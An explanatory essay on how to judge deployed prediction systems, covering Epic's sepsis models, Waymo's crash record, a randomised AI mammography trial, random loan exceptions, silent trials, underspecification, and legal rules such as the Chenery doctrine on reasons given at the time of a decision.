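
### Sepsis alerts that followed the doctors

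Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if treatment starts early. In 2018 Epic, which supplies hospitals with patient-record software, released a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its AUC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. It missed 67% of patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts in 18% of all stays.

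*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model's scores in the 2021 study often crossed the alert threshold only after staff had given antibiotics or measured lactate, a blood test used when doctors suspect sepsis. The model used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis.

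Kamran and colleagues tested this at the same medical centre, using 77,582 hospital stays, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. They calculated the model's performance three times, each time leaving out more of the later predictions.

| Predictions included | AUC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All predictions until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
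| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. The model's predictions made before such orders were no better than guessing, but a hospital that looked only at the first row would think it had a good model.

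Part of the drop may occur because any model has less information about a patient early in a stay. To check this, Kamran and colleagues built a basic model that used vital signs, nurses' scores, demographics and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 between the second and third tests, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Much of the drop could therefore come from predicting earlier, and the rest is consistent with the Epic model relying on doctors' actions. Whichever cause mattered more, the Epic model did not help doctors find cases they had not yet recognised.

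### The second sepsis model

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own patients' records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. Leaving out predictions made after the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture lowered the range only slightly, to 0.80–0.90. Among the sepsis cases the model caught, the typical warning came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the health system.

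This is good evidence that the new model detects illness before doctors act on it, but the model still produces many false alarms. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 in one health system and 37 in another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results.

The outcome used to test the model also depends partly on what doctors do. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. An alert for a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated would therefore count as a false alarm. An alert could also prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that later make the prediction look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy. But a large effect is less likely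 because the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the new model arrived, and all four health systems had already been using alerts from the old one.

The definition may also date sepsis too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the patient met the standard definition. A warning three hours before the official onset could therefore still come hours later than doctors would want.

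### How often hospitals check their models

Wong and colleagues report that 731 hospitals were using the new sepsis model in August 2025, while more than 100 health-care organisations still used the original. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that published tests of the original gave AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. Because the results varied so much, a hospital could not know how well the model worked for its own patients without checking.

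Many hospitals use predictive models without testing their accuracy on local data. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, analysed a 2023 survey in which 65% of hospitals reported using predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested for bias. These figures are weak evidence of how good the tests were. A hospital could truthfully report that it had evaluated its sepsis model even if it had included every prediction until discharge, which would have given an AUC of about 0.87.

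Monitoring a model in use is harder than testing it beforehand, because doctors respond to its predictions and so change the outcomes. Wong and colleagues write that this problem has no standard solution. They would have preferred to run both sepsis models without showing anyone the alerts, but the hospitals relied on the alerts to care for patients.

### Waymo's record on city streets

Outcomes are more informative about driverless taxis, because an injury in a crash is close to what people want to prevent and there is a long record of human driving for comparison. Waymo, the taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has published an analysis of 271.3 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver in and around five US cities up to June 2026. The cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That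 is 82% lower, or 841 fewer crashes over the same distance.

The reduction varied by type of crash.

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo's cars |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Involving a single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 |

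The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year, although the newspaper's own analysis found that the company's crash rate per mile was falling. The rate matters more than the number of crashes, which rises as Waymo puts more cars on the road.

The estimate for human drivers depends on several assumptions. Waymo raises the police figures because about 32% of injury crashes in the US go unreported. Without that adjustment, Waymo's crash rate would still be about 74% lower than the rate for human drivers. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to be busier and more dangerous.

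Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), of the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reached a similar result by another method in *Rise of the machines*. They read companies' incident reports and judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes involving driverless Waymo cars over about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024. The crash rate was 68% lower than for human drivers, and the rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The researchers relied on Waymo for the mileage figures, because no national rule requires companies to report them.

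The human crash rate used as a benchmark can vary widely for a single city. For San Francisco, Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27 for the wider urban area. The two analyses also count Waymo's own crashes differently. Both still find that Waymo's crash rate is much lower than the human rate, by 90% in Waymo's analysis and 76% in the other.

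Part of the reduction in injuries comes from cars being empty rather than from how they were driven. Of the 64 cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 had nobody inside who could be hurt. This does not affect the 68% figure, which includes crashes without injuries.

Neither analysis provides much evidence about deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles. At the rate they give for human drivers, people driving that distance would have about 1.1 fatal crashes on average, and would have none about a third of the time. Waymo says that even its longer record is too short to show a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes.

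The record also combines different versions of the software. If a new version doubled the rate of injury crashes and drove 5 million miles before anyone noticed, the overall rate would rise only from 0.67 to about 0.68 per million miles, and Waymo could still report a reduction of 82%. A long record is therefore better evidence about the cars' past performance than about the latest update.

### Comparisons without random assignment

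Nobody assigned trips at random to Waymo and human drivers, so the trips may differ in ways that affect crash risk. For instance, Waymo adjusts for location but not for time of day. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports another objection, that comparing new cars full of sensors with ordinary traffic, including old cars and distracted drivers, mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking.

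Waymo's reply is a study of insurance claims over about 25 million miles, which the insurer Swiss Re carried out with the company. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and 92% fewer than all human-driven cars. The small difference answers much of the objection about old vehicles. The study does not show how Waymo would compare with a careful, sober driver, but that comparison is not needed to judge whether the cars are safer than current traffic.

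In both analyses, human drivers had more than five times as many injury crashes per mile as Waymo. Differences in the trips or in crash reporting would have to be large to explain the whole gap. Differences in lighting or in the age of cars could change the estimate, but they are unlikely to account for all of it.

A smaller difference would be much harder to interpret. Suppose 10% of a hospital's sepsis patients died in the year before it introduced an alert and 9% died in the year after. The alert may have saved lives, but a new antibiotic policy could have done so instead. Doctors might also have started diagnosing milder cases, which would lower the death rate even if no patient's chances improved. Wong and colleagues did not measure the new model's effect on deaths, so their study shows that it predicts sepsis fairly well, but not that using it helps patients.

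Observational data can also contain a true pattern without showing what would happen if people acted on it. The pneumonia data contained little evidence of how patients with asthma would have done at home, because hospitals usually admitted them. Random assignment would have provided that evidence, but doctors could not ethically deny intensive care to patients they believed needed it.

### Freeway construction zones

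On 5 November 2026, three Waymo taxis entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic in San Francisco. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles responded on 11 November by banning the company's driverless cars from freeways. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions. It also restricted freeway driving in its other markets.

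These incidents do not contradict the 82% figure, which leaves out freeways. They would not have changed it much even if Waymo had included freeways, because the figure counts injury crashes and the cars did not hit anyone, which may have been luck. A car that fails to recognise freeway closures could have almost the same record on city streets as one that recognises them, so by Bayes' rule the record is very weak evidence of which kind of car Waymo has.

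Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that Waymo had already paused freeway service in May after similar incidents, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to freeways in July. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV said that the November incidents occurred despite the corrective actions taken after May. A lack of crashes between July and November would have been poor evidence that those actions had worked.

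Waymo stopped service in May without waiting for crashes. The Arizona Daily Star reports that the pause included Phoenix, although federal data showed no incidents there involving Waymo cars and freeway construction. The company could act on what its cars had done elsewhere, which a table of Phoenix crashes would not have shown.

Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of US state highway safety offices, argued by contrast that people should judge these technologies by data from millions of miles and not overreact to a viral video or an isolated incident, in a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive. Such data is useful for finding out whether Waymo's cars crash less often than people do, but a single clear failure is enough to show that the cars sometimes cannot recognise a construction closure. According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued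 that companies can use dashboards of total crashes as public relations that plays down such unusual cases.

Waymo says it decides whether each version of its system is safe enough before releasing it, using a "safety case", a structured argument supported by test results. It describes the crash record as a later check on that process and does not claim that the record proves its cars are safe enough. Teoh and colleagues likewise write that a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a driverless service "safe". To have the ban lifted, Waymo has to give the DMV evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

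## Randomised trials and designed tests of deployed systems

Comparisons between Waymo's cars and human drivers can be disputed because their trips may differ. A randomised trial largely avoids this problem by choosing at random who gets the new system, which makes it the best case for judging a system by its outcomes.

### A trial of AI in breast screening

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Swedish breast screening. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 105,934 women to this practice or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

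| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Cancers between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the AI also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

The difference in the share of cancers found was statistically significant, but the 12% difference in cancers diagnosed between screenings (82 with AI, 93 without) was not. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer such cancers with AI to 18% more. The researchers had planned to test whether AI was at most 20% worse on this measure, and the result met that standard. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI doesn't miss many more cancers, but weak evidence that it misses fewer.

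Random assignment rules out many other explanations for the results. Women who were younger, had dense breasts or had a family history of cancer were equally likely to be in either group. A new scanner or treatment would have affected both groups. Chance differences remain, but the intervals allow for them. The trial also measured what happened when radiologists acted on the AI's output, which a test on old images cannot measure.

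People still have to interpret the outcomes. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, yet the AI group had only 11 fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings. That leaves 65 more cancers in the AI group. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the group had that many more to begin with, so most of the extra ones would probably not have come to light within two years without AI. Some might have appeared later and been harder to treat, and others might never have caused harm, but both kinds count as successes in the 80.5% figure.

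### Evidence for a policy, not for its reasons

The researchers varied whether radiologists used the AI, but not what its scores were based on. The results therefore support a policy of using the AI, but they would have been the same if another program had produced the same scores and marks for different reasons. A hospital deciding whether to adopt the AI may not need to know why it gives the scores it does, just as doctors can prescribe paracetamol on the strength of clinical trials without knowing exactly how it works.

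A radiologist looking at one flagged image has more reason to ask why the software flagged it. In *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 120 images with cancer that two other mammography programs had both rated among the riskiest 5%. Each program had marked the cancer in the right place in all but one image.

Marks on earlier images were less accurate. In *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms* (2026), the same team studied women whose images received high scores both two and four years before their diagnosis. On the images from four years before, the two programs marked the site of the later cancer in only 61% and 57% of cases. In the rest, the score correctly identified a woman who would develop cancer, but the mark was in the wrong place. The programs may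 have detected a general sign of risk, or the high scores may have been coincidence. Someone who compared only scores and diagnoses would count all these cases as successes.

A trial's result also applies most directly to the version tested, which here was Transpara 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared it with version 2.1 on 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. Among 200 cancers that appeared between screenings, the number with the top score fell only from 90 to 89. But 24 lost the top score and 23 others gained it, so about a quarter of the cancers with the top score were different ones.

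Version 2.1 became available to hospitals in December 2024, more than a year before the trial's final results came out. This version is probably better overall, but the trial provides only indirect evidence for it.

### Random exceptions to a lender's refusals

A lender can use random assignment to learn about the applicants it refuses. Suppose it gives each of the 400 applicants its model refused a 5% chance of approval. It approves 20 of them this way, and 12 repay. Each randomly approved applicant represents 20 refused applicants (1/0.05), so the lender estimates that 12 × 20 = 240 of the 400 would have repaid and that the model was right to refuse the other 160. Adding the 570 borrowers the model approved who repaid gives 730 correct decisions out of 1,000, or 73%.

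Statisticians call this method inverse-probability weighting. The general formula is:

estimated number who would repay = Σ (A_i × Y_i / p_i)

Here p_i is the probability that the lender approves applicant i. A_i is 1 if the lender approves the applicant and 0 if not, and Y_i is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not. The lender needs to know Y_i only for the people it approves. An applicant who would repay adds 1/p_i to the total with probability p_i and nothing otherwise, which averages to 1. The estimate is therefore correct on average, as long as the lender knows every p_i and none is zero.

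Without the exceptions, the share of correct decisions could have been anything from 57% to 97%. The twenty exceptions narrow this range only to 65–83%, because the 95% interval for the repayment rate among refused applicants runs from about 36% to 81%. On the point estimate, approving everyone would have been right 81% of the time, so the model may be less accurate than that policy. But the interval for the repayment rate includes 50%, at which the two would be equally accurate.

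The lender would need about 370 random approvals to estimate the repayment rate to within five percentage points. If each refused applicant had a 5% chance of random approval, that would take about 7,400 refused applicants.

The number of people selected also varies by chance. If 25 applicants had been selected and 15 had repaid, the rate would still be 60%, but the formula would give 300 instead of 240. Analysts often correct for this by dividing by the total of the weights, which here is 25 × 20 = 500. The result is 300/500 = 60%, or 240 of the 400.

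The lender could reduce its losses by giving the weakest applicants only a 1% chance of approval. But each repayment from that group would then count as 100 repayments, so a single loan could change the estimate by the equivalent of a quarter of all the refused applicants.

Random exceptions can also help the lender evaluate a rule it has not yet adopted. Suppose 6 of the 20 selected applicants had a predicted chance of repayment between 80% and 90%, and 5 of them repaid. Weighting suggests that lowering the threshold from 90% to 80% would add about 120 loans, of which about 100 would be repaid. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation, and *AI as an intervention* recommends it for choosing between medical models before an expensive trial.

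The exceptions raise ethical problems. Eight of the 20 borrowers default and are left with debts and damaged credit records. The lender also treats applicants with identical files differently, which it may find hard to justify to those it refuses. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, note that people often object to using randomisation to choose between models that disagree.

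Making no exceptions also has a downside, because the lender may keep refusing hundreds of people who would repay. A loan lottery seems defensible if the lender keeps the loans small, although the results would then apply only to small loans. Releasing defendants at random when a judge thinks they are dangerous would be much harder to defend, because other people could get hurt.

### Silent running

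In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, a hospital tests a model on current patients while hiding its predictions from staff. The predictions cannot affect the patients' care, so they cannot cause or prevent the events they predict.

*The silent trial* describes a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants. Its AUC was 0.90 in earlier testing but fell to 0.50, no better than guessing, in a silent trial. The developers found that the infants' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the format of the images had changed. After they corrected for these differences, the AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial data. The initial failure suggests that the model had relied on features of the old data that had little to do with blocked kidneys.

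Smaller drops in performance seem to be common. *DEPLOYR* reports a silent trial of 12 models for predicting laboratory results, in which AUCs were generally several percentage points lower than on past data, possibly because some information in the hospital's database was not available to the models when they made their predictions. A test on old records can miss this problem because the records may include details that staff added later.

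*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a six-month silent trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, in which a model predicted how long each of 1,052 patients would stay. The model made each prediction on admission, and the hospital stored it out of the doctors' sight, so the predictions were fixed before anyone knew the outcomes.

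Outcomes in a silent trial still depend on the care that patients already receive. The pneumonia model that treated asthma as a sign of low risk would have passed a silent trial, because doctors would have kept sending patients with asthma to intensive care. A silent trial also can't show whether staff would respond well to the predictions. Patients may come to harm if the model detects a danger that staff have missed, so a hospital should decide in advance when to alert them.

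### Changing one input

A lender can test a basis for its decisions more directly by changing one input, keeping the others fixed and checking whether the decision changes. For example, it could change only the brand of phone in the 600 approved applications. If the model now refuses 90 of them, its decisions depend partly on phone brand. Luo and Peng used the same idea when they replaced a correct answer in an agent's documents with a wrong one.

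If changing an input changes no decisions, the model may still be getting the same information from somewhere else, such as the version of the app that the applicant used. Some changes create impossible applicants, such as a 22-year-old with 15 years in the same job, and the model's response to them reveals little about how it treats real people. Even a clear result shows only that the model relies on an input, and people still have to decide whether it should.

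D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this a contrastive evaluation in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. It is one of three kinds of stress test they describe, which all check behaviour an ordinary accuracy test can miss. A stratified evaluation compares a model's performance across groups, such as employees and the self-employed. A shifted evaluation tests the model under different conditions, such as on images from a new type of camera.

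D'Amour and colleagues tested a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. Hospitals usually do routine blood tests in the morning and extra tests when a patient needs closer monitoring, so a model could use the timing and choice of tests as a clue to what doctors think. The researchers shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to diagnosing kidney injury, and the predictions changed substantially. Some of the change may have been appropriate, because kidney function varies during the day and the removed tests contain some medical information. But a model trained without the times did just as well on the ordinary test, so accurate prediction there did not require them.

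Some guidance now requires stress tests before a system goes into use. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* requires developers to document these tests before moving on from silent running, and suggests images distorted by metal or showing anatomy unlike anything in the training data.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

D'Amour and colleagues also found that two kidney models reacted differently to these changes, even though they differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the chance elements of training. They call this problem underspecification, which occurs when the same training process can produce many models that score equally well in testing but differ in ways that matter in use.

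Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic. It has two unknowns: β, the rate at which an infected person infects others, and D, the average number of days that someone stays infectious. Early in the epidemic, infections grow at a daily rate of about:

β − 1/D

The growth rate is 0.3 if β is 0.5 and D is 5 days, and also if β is 0.4 and D is 10 days, so both versions fit the early case numbers equally well. But the model predicts that 23% of the population will be infected at the peak with the first pair of values and 40% with the second. A separate study of how long patients stay infectious would show which pair is right, but more data from the early weeks would not.

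The researchers found the same pattern in neural networks. They trained 50 image-recognition models that differed only in their random seeds. Accuracy on ordinary photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on ordinary photographs did little to predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease also varied more in performance on images from a camera type absent from their training data.

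Training another model would not have solved the asthma problem, because any model that fitted the pneumonia records well would have learned the same pattern. When a task is underspecified, however, a model with a sounder basis for its predictions may score just as well as the others. Developers can then choose it without losing accuracy, but only if they have a test that can identify it. They also have to repeat the test whenever they retrain, because the same training method can produce a model that fails.

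### Later studies of equally accurate models

In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained groups of 100 neural networks, varying only chance elements such as the starting settings and the order of the training data. They then compared which inputs mattered most to pairs of models that gave the same answer to the same case. They measured how far the two models' lists of important inputs overlapped, so two lists of ten with four inputs in common would have an overlap of 40%. The results suggest that models can reach the same answer by relying on different inputs, which the researchers call "decision-basis multiplicity". They caution that the tools that produce these lists cannot conclusively show how a model works inside.

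Scoring rules can reach the same decision on different bases. Singh and Castillo studied RisCanvi, a system that Catalan prisons use to assess inmates' risk of reoffending. They built 78 alternative scoring rules with similar accuracy but very different weights for the same factors. Two rules chosen at random made the same prediction about a randomly chosen inmate 91% of the time. By their formula, this agreement could be as low as 54% for 78 rules that each make the wrong prediction for 35% of inmates.

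This result supports people who care only about outcomes, because choosing a different rule would have changed few predictions. But the rules may have agreed partly because all of them had to treat signs of rehabilitation as lowering risk and have similar error rates for different groups of inmates. At least one rule also disagreed with the others about roughly 30% of inmates, most of them close to the threshold. Singh and Castillo suggest giving each inmate the lowest risk score that any of the rules produces.

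A similar problem arises in lending. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) points out that an applicant may have grounds to question a refusal if an equally accurate model would have approved the loan. A 95% repayment rate on the lender's loans would not show that the refusal was justified.

The evidence on language models is also mixed. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) gives an example of two versions of a model that both score 60% but share only 20% of their predictions. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared fifty training runs and found that the early, general stage of training was largely stable across random seeds. Developers therefore can't tell how much models with equal scores differ without comparing their answers case by case.

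### Which claims each test supports

The lender based three claims on its 95% repayment rate, and no single test supports all three. Even the mammography trial cannot show that AI helped a particular woman, because two radiologists might have found her cancer without it.

| Test | A particular decision turned out well | The system tends to decide well | The basis is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | No, it compares groups | Strong evidence for the tested version, used in the same way on similar people | Weak evidence, since different bases can give the same results |
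| Random exceptions | Only for the people selected | Good evidence about refusals, if there are enough exceptions | Weak evidence, for the same reason |
| Silent running | Shows whether a prediction was right, but nobody acted on it | Good evidence of accuracy on current cases, but not of benefit | Can expose reliance on data that are missing or have changed |
| Changing one input | No, there is no real outcome | No | Good evidence of whether the model relies on that input, but people must judge whether it should |
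| Stratified and shifted stress tests | Only for the cases in the test | Evidence for the groups and conditions tested | Can rule out some unsound bases, but not those that pass the same tests |

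## Legal rules that judge a decision by the reasons given at the time

Testing an automated system can show that it tends to decide well, but a person who challenges one refusal in court wants to know whether that decision had a proper ground. Judges faced this question long before computers made decisions, mainly in disputes over government agencies. Some legal rules limit judges to the reasons the agency gave when it acted, while others let a badly reasoned decision stand because the result was right.

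### The Chenery rule

The main US rule comes from the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). A utility holding company needed the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, to approve its reorganisation. While the SEC was considering the plans, the company's managers bought about 8% of its preferred shares for roughly $328,000. Under the latest plan, those shares would have become stock with a book value of about $1.16 million. The SEC found no dishonesty, but it approved the plan only after the company changed it to require the managers to give up the shares for the purchase price plus 4% interest.

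The SEC said it was applying a rule, already established by courts, that barred managers from trading in their company's shares during a reorganisation. The Supreme Court found that no such rule existed. The SEC then defended its order by arguing instead that managers control the timing of a reorganisation, and that it knew from experience how much power this gave them. The Court accepted that the SEC could have acted on such grounds, but it had not done so, and the Court judged the order by "what the Commission did, not by what it might have done".

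The Court gave two main reasons. Congress had left it to the SEC to decide what was fair to investors, so a court that upheld the order on its own policy grounds would be making the SEC's decision for it. Courts also cannot review a decision properly unless they know the grounds for it. Justice Hugo Black, writing for the three dissenters, argued that the SEC's grounds were clear enough and that the ruling merely required it to "use more words".

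Later events partly support Black. The SEC reconsidered the case, reached the same result and justified it by its own experience. In *SEC v. Chenery Corp* (1947), the Supreme Court upheld the new order. The managers were no better off, but the SEC had now made the policy judgement that was missing from its first order.

### Fuller explanations and new reasons

The Court restated the rule in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). The case concerned DACA, a programme that let about 700,000 people who had come to the US as children avoid deportation and apply for work permits. In September 2017 the acting head of the department, Elaine Duke, ended the programme because the Attorney General had concluded that it was unlawful. After a court found her explanation inadequate, her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, wrote a second memo defending the decision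 on three grounds: that the programme was unlawful, that its legality was at least doubtful, and that there were policy reasons for ending it, such as a preference for judging cases one by one.

The Court refused to consider the second and third reasons. An agency defending an earlier decision may explain its original reason more fully but may not add new ones. The Court treated doubt about the programme's legality as a new reason because an agency might choose to keep a programme despite such doubt, but presumably must act if the programme is illegal. Nielsen could have used all three reasons if she had made a new decision and followed the required procedures.

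The same distinction can be made for a loan, although the rule applies to federal agencies, not private lenders. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that her debts are too high. If the lender later adds that they take up 46% of her income and its limit is 40%, it is explaining the same reason, whereas adding that she has been in her job for only five months would give a new one.

The Court argued that the rule lets the public respond promptly to an agency's reasons, gives people confidence that the agency did not invent them for a lawsuit, and spares its opponents from answering a changing case. The government called making a new decision "an idle and useless formality". According to the Federalist Society, a conservative legal organisation, Justice Brett Kavanaugh said the Court should have considered Nielsen's memo, which he thought reasonably explained the decision. He argued that the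 rule restricts what an agency's lawyers may say in court, not what its officials may say, but the majority replied that "the problem is the timing, not the speaker".

All parties agreed that the department could end DACA. The Court still set the decision aside, because Duke had not considered keeping the protection from deportation while ending the work permits and other benefits, or how much people had come to rely on the programme. The government argued that it was reasonable to treat the protection and the benefits as linked. The Court answered that even if there was a valid reason to link them, this would not show that the department had considered separating them.

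The rule prevents an agency from replacing its reasons later, but a reason can be false from the start. An automated system that gives a false reason when it makes a decision would satisfy a rule that only required reasons to be given at the time.

### The European duty to give reasons

EU treaty law requires EU institutions to state reasons for their decisions. In *Record Sufficiency*, a paper on what decision records should contain, Brandes (2026) explains that the Court of Justice of the European Union treats missing or inadequate reasons as a procedural defect, separate from whether the decision is lawful in substance. A decision can therefore fail for lack of reasons even if nobody has shown that it was wrong.

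EU data protection law gives people a related right against companies that make fully automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a woman whose application for a €10-a-month phone contract failed an automated credit check. Dun & Bradstreet, which had carried out the check, gave her a score and said it had weighted certain data about her equally. The score indicated very good credit, but the phone company had rejected her as a poor risk. The Austrian court that referred the case saw clear signs that Dun & Bradstreet's information was false.

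The Court of Justice ruled that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company could work this out by changing one input at a time, as in the tests described earlier.

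Unlike the Chenery rule, this right allows a company to write its explanation long after the decision, but the explanation must describe how the system actually reached its result. Similarly, US credit notices must accurately describe the factors a lender considered.

An applicant usually cannot check such an explanation herself. An expert in CK's case therefore proposed that the company also provide a list of the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. Such a list could contain other people's data, and companies often regard their scoring methods as trade secrets. The Court ruled that a company that objects on either ground must give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the applicant may see. Austria could not keep a general rule that denied access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret.

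The right can take years to enforce. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the company owed CK a better explanation, and the Court of Justice ruled more than five years later.

### When a right result saves a badly reasoned decision

Appeal courts are usually more lenient with lower courts than with agencies. The Chenery judgment itself repeats the settled rule that an appeal court must uphold a correct result even if the lower court "gave a wrong reason". Sending the case back for the lower court to make the same decision again would be wasteful. Stack (2007), a law professor's study of the Chenery rule, adds that the Supreme Court regularly upholds laws on grounds that Congress did not state.

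Another rule, harmless error, lets a decision stand despite a mistake that made no meaningful difference. For example, if a trial judge wrongly lets a jury hear about a defendant's old conviction, but clear video shows him committing the robbery, an appeal court may uphold the guilty verdict. For most constitutional errors in criminal trials, *Chapman v. California* (1967) requires the prosecution to show beyond a reasonable doubt that the error did not contribute to the verdict. The US Administrative Procedure Act also requires courts to consider whether an agency's error caused any harm, so an agency can be subject to both the Chenery rule and the harmless-error rule.

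England has a similar test for challenges to public decisions. Under section 31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act 1981, which Parliament added in 2015, the High Court must refuse a remedy if it is "highly likely" that the outcome for the applicant would not have been substantially different without the unlawful conduct. Judges can make an exception for reasons of exceptional public interest. "Outcome" here means the decision the applicant received, not what happened afterwards.

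### Who may supply the right reason

These rules differ largely because of who has the authority to decide. An appeal court can answer a question of law itself, so it can replace a lower court's bad argument with a good one. It could not do the same for the SEC, because Congress had given the SEC the power to decide what was fair to investors. The Chenery judgment applies the same principle to jury decisions. If a result depends on a fact that only a jury may determine, and no jury has done so, the appeal court cannot determine that fact itself.

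This does not explain the English test, which also applies when the law leaves a choice to a minister or a local council. In those cases, the judge has to predict what the same decision-maker would have done without the error. This causal question can be hard to answer without starting to judge the decision itself.

It is much easier to predict what the decision would have been without a mistake when software always gives the same output for the same input. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose predicted chance of repayment is at least 90% and refuses everyone else. An applicant is refused with a score of 62% because her file wrongly shows three defaults. If her score with the correct file is 84%, the lender would have refused her anyway. If it is 93%, she would have got the loan without the mistake.

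Even at 84%, the rerun shows only that the same model would have refused her again, not that the refusal had a sound basis. If the lender's notice gave the defaults as the reason, that reason was based on false information, and she may want the file corrected before she applies elsewhere.

None of these rules allows a court to uphold a decision merely because later events turned out well. An appeal court that upholds a decision on another ground relies on one that already supported it, and a court deciding whether an error was harmless asks whether the decision would have been the same without it. These rules therefore give little support to the lender who infers good reasons from a 95% repayment rate. They do support the narrower claim that a flawed reason need not always undo a decision.

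### Long experience without measured effects

US courts have applied the Chenery rule for more than eighty years, often in disputes where officials had a strong motive to improve their reasons after the decision. This is evidence that judges see reasons given after the decision as a recurring problem, and that agencies can operate under a rule against them. The rule makes it harder for officials to rewrite their reasons using hindsight, which also affects judgements of negligence.

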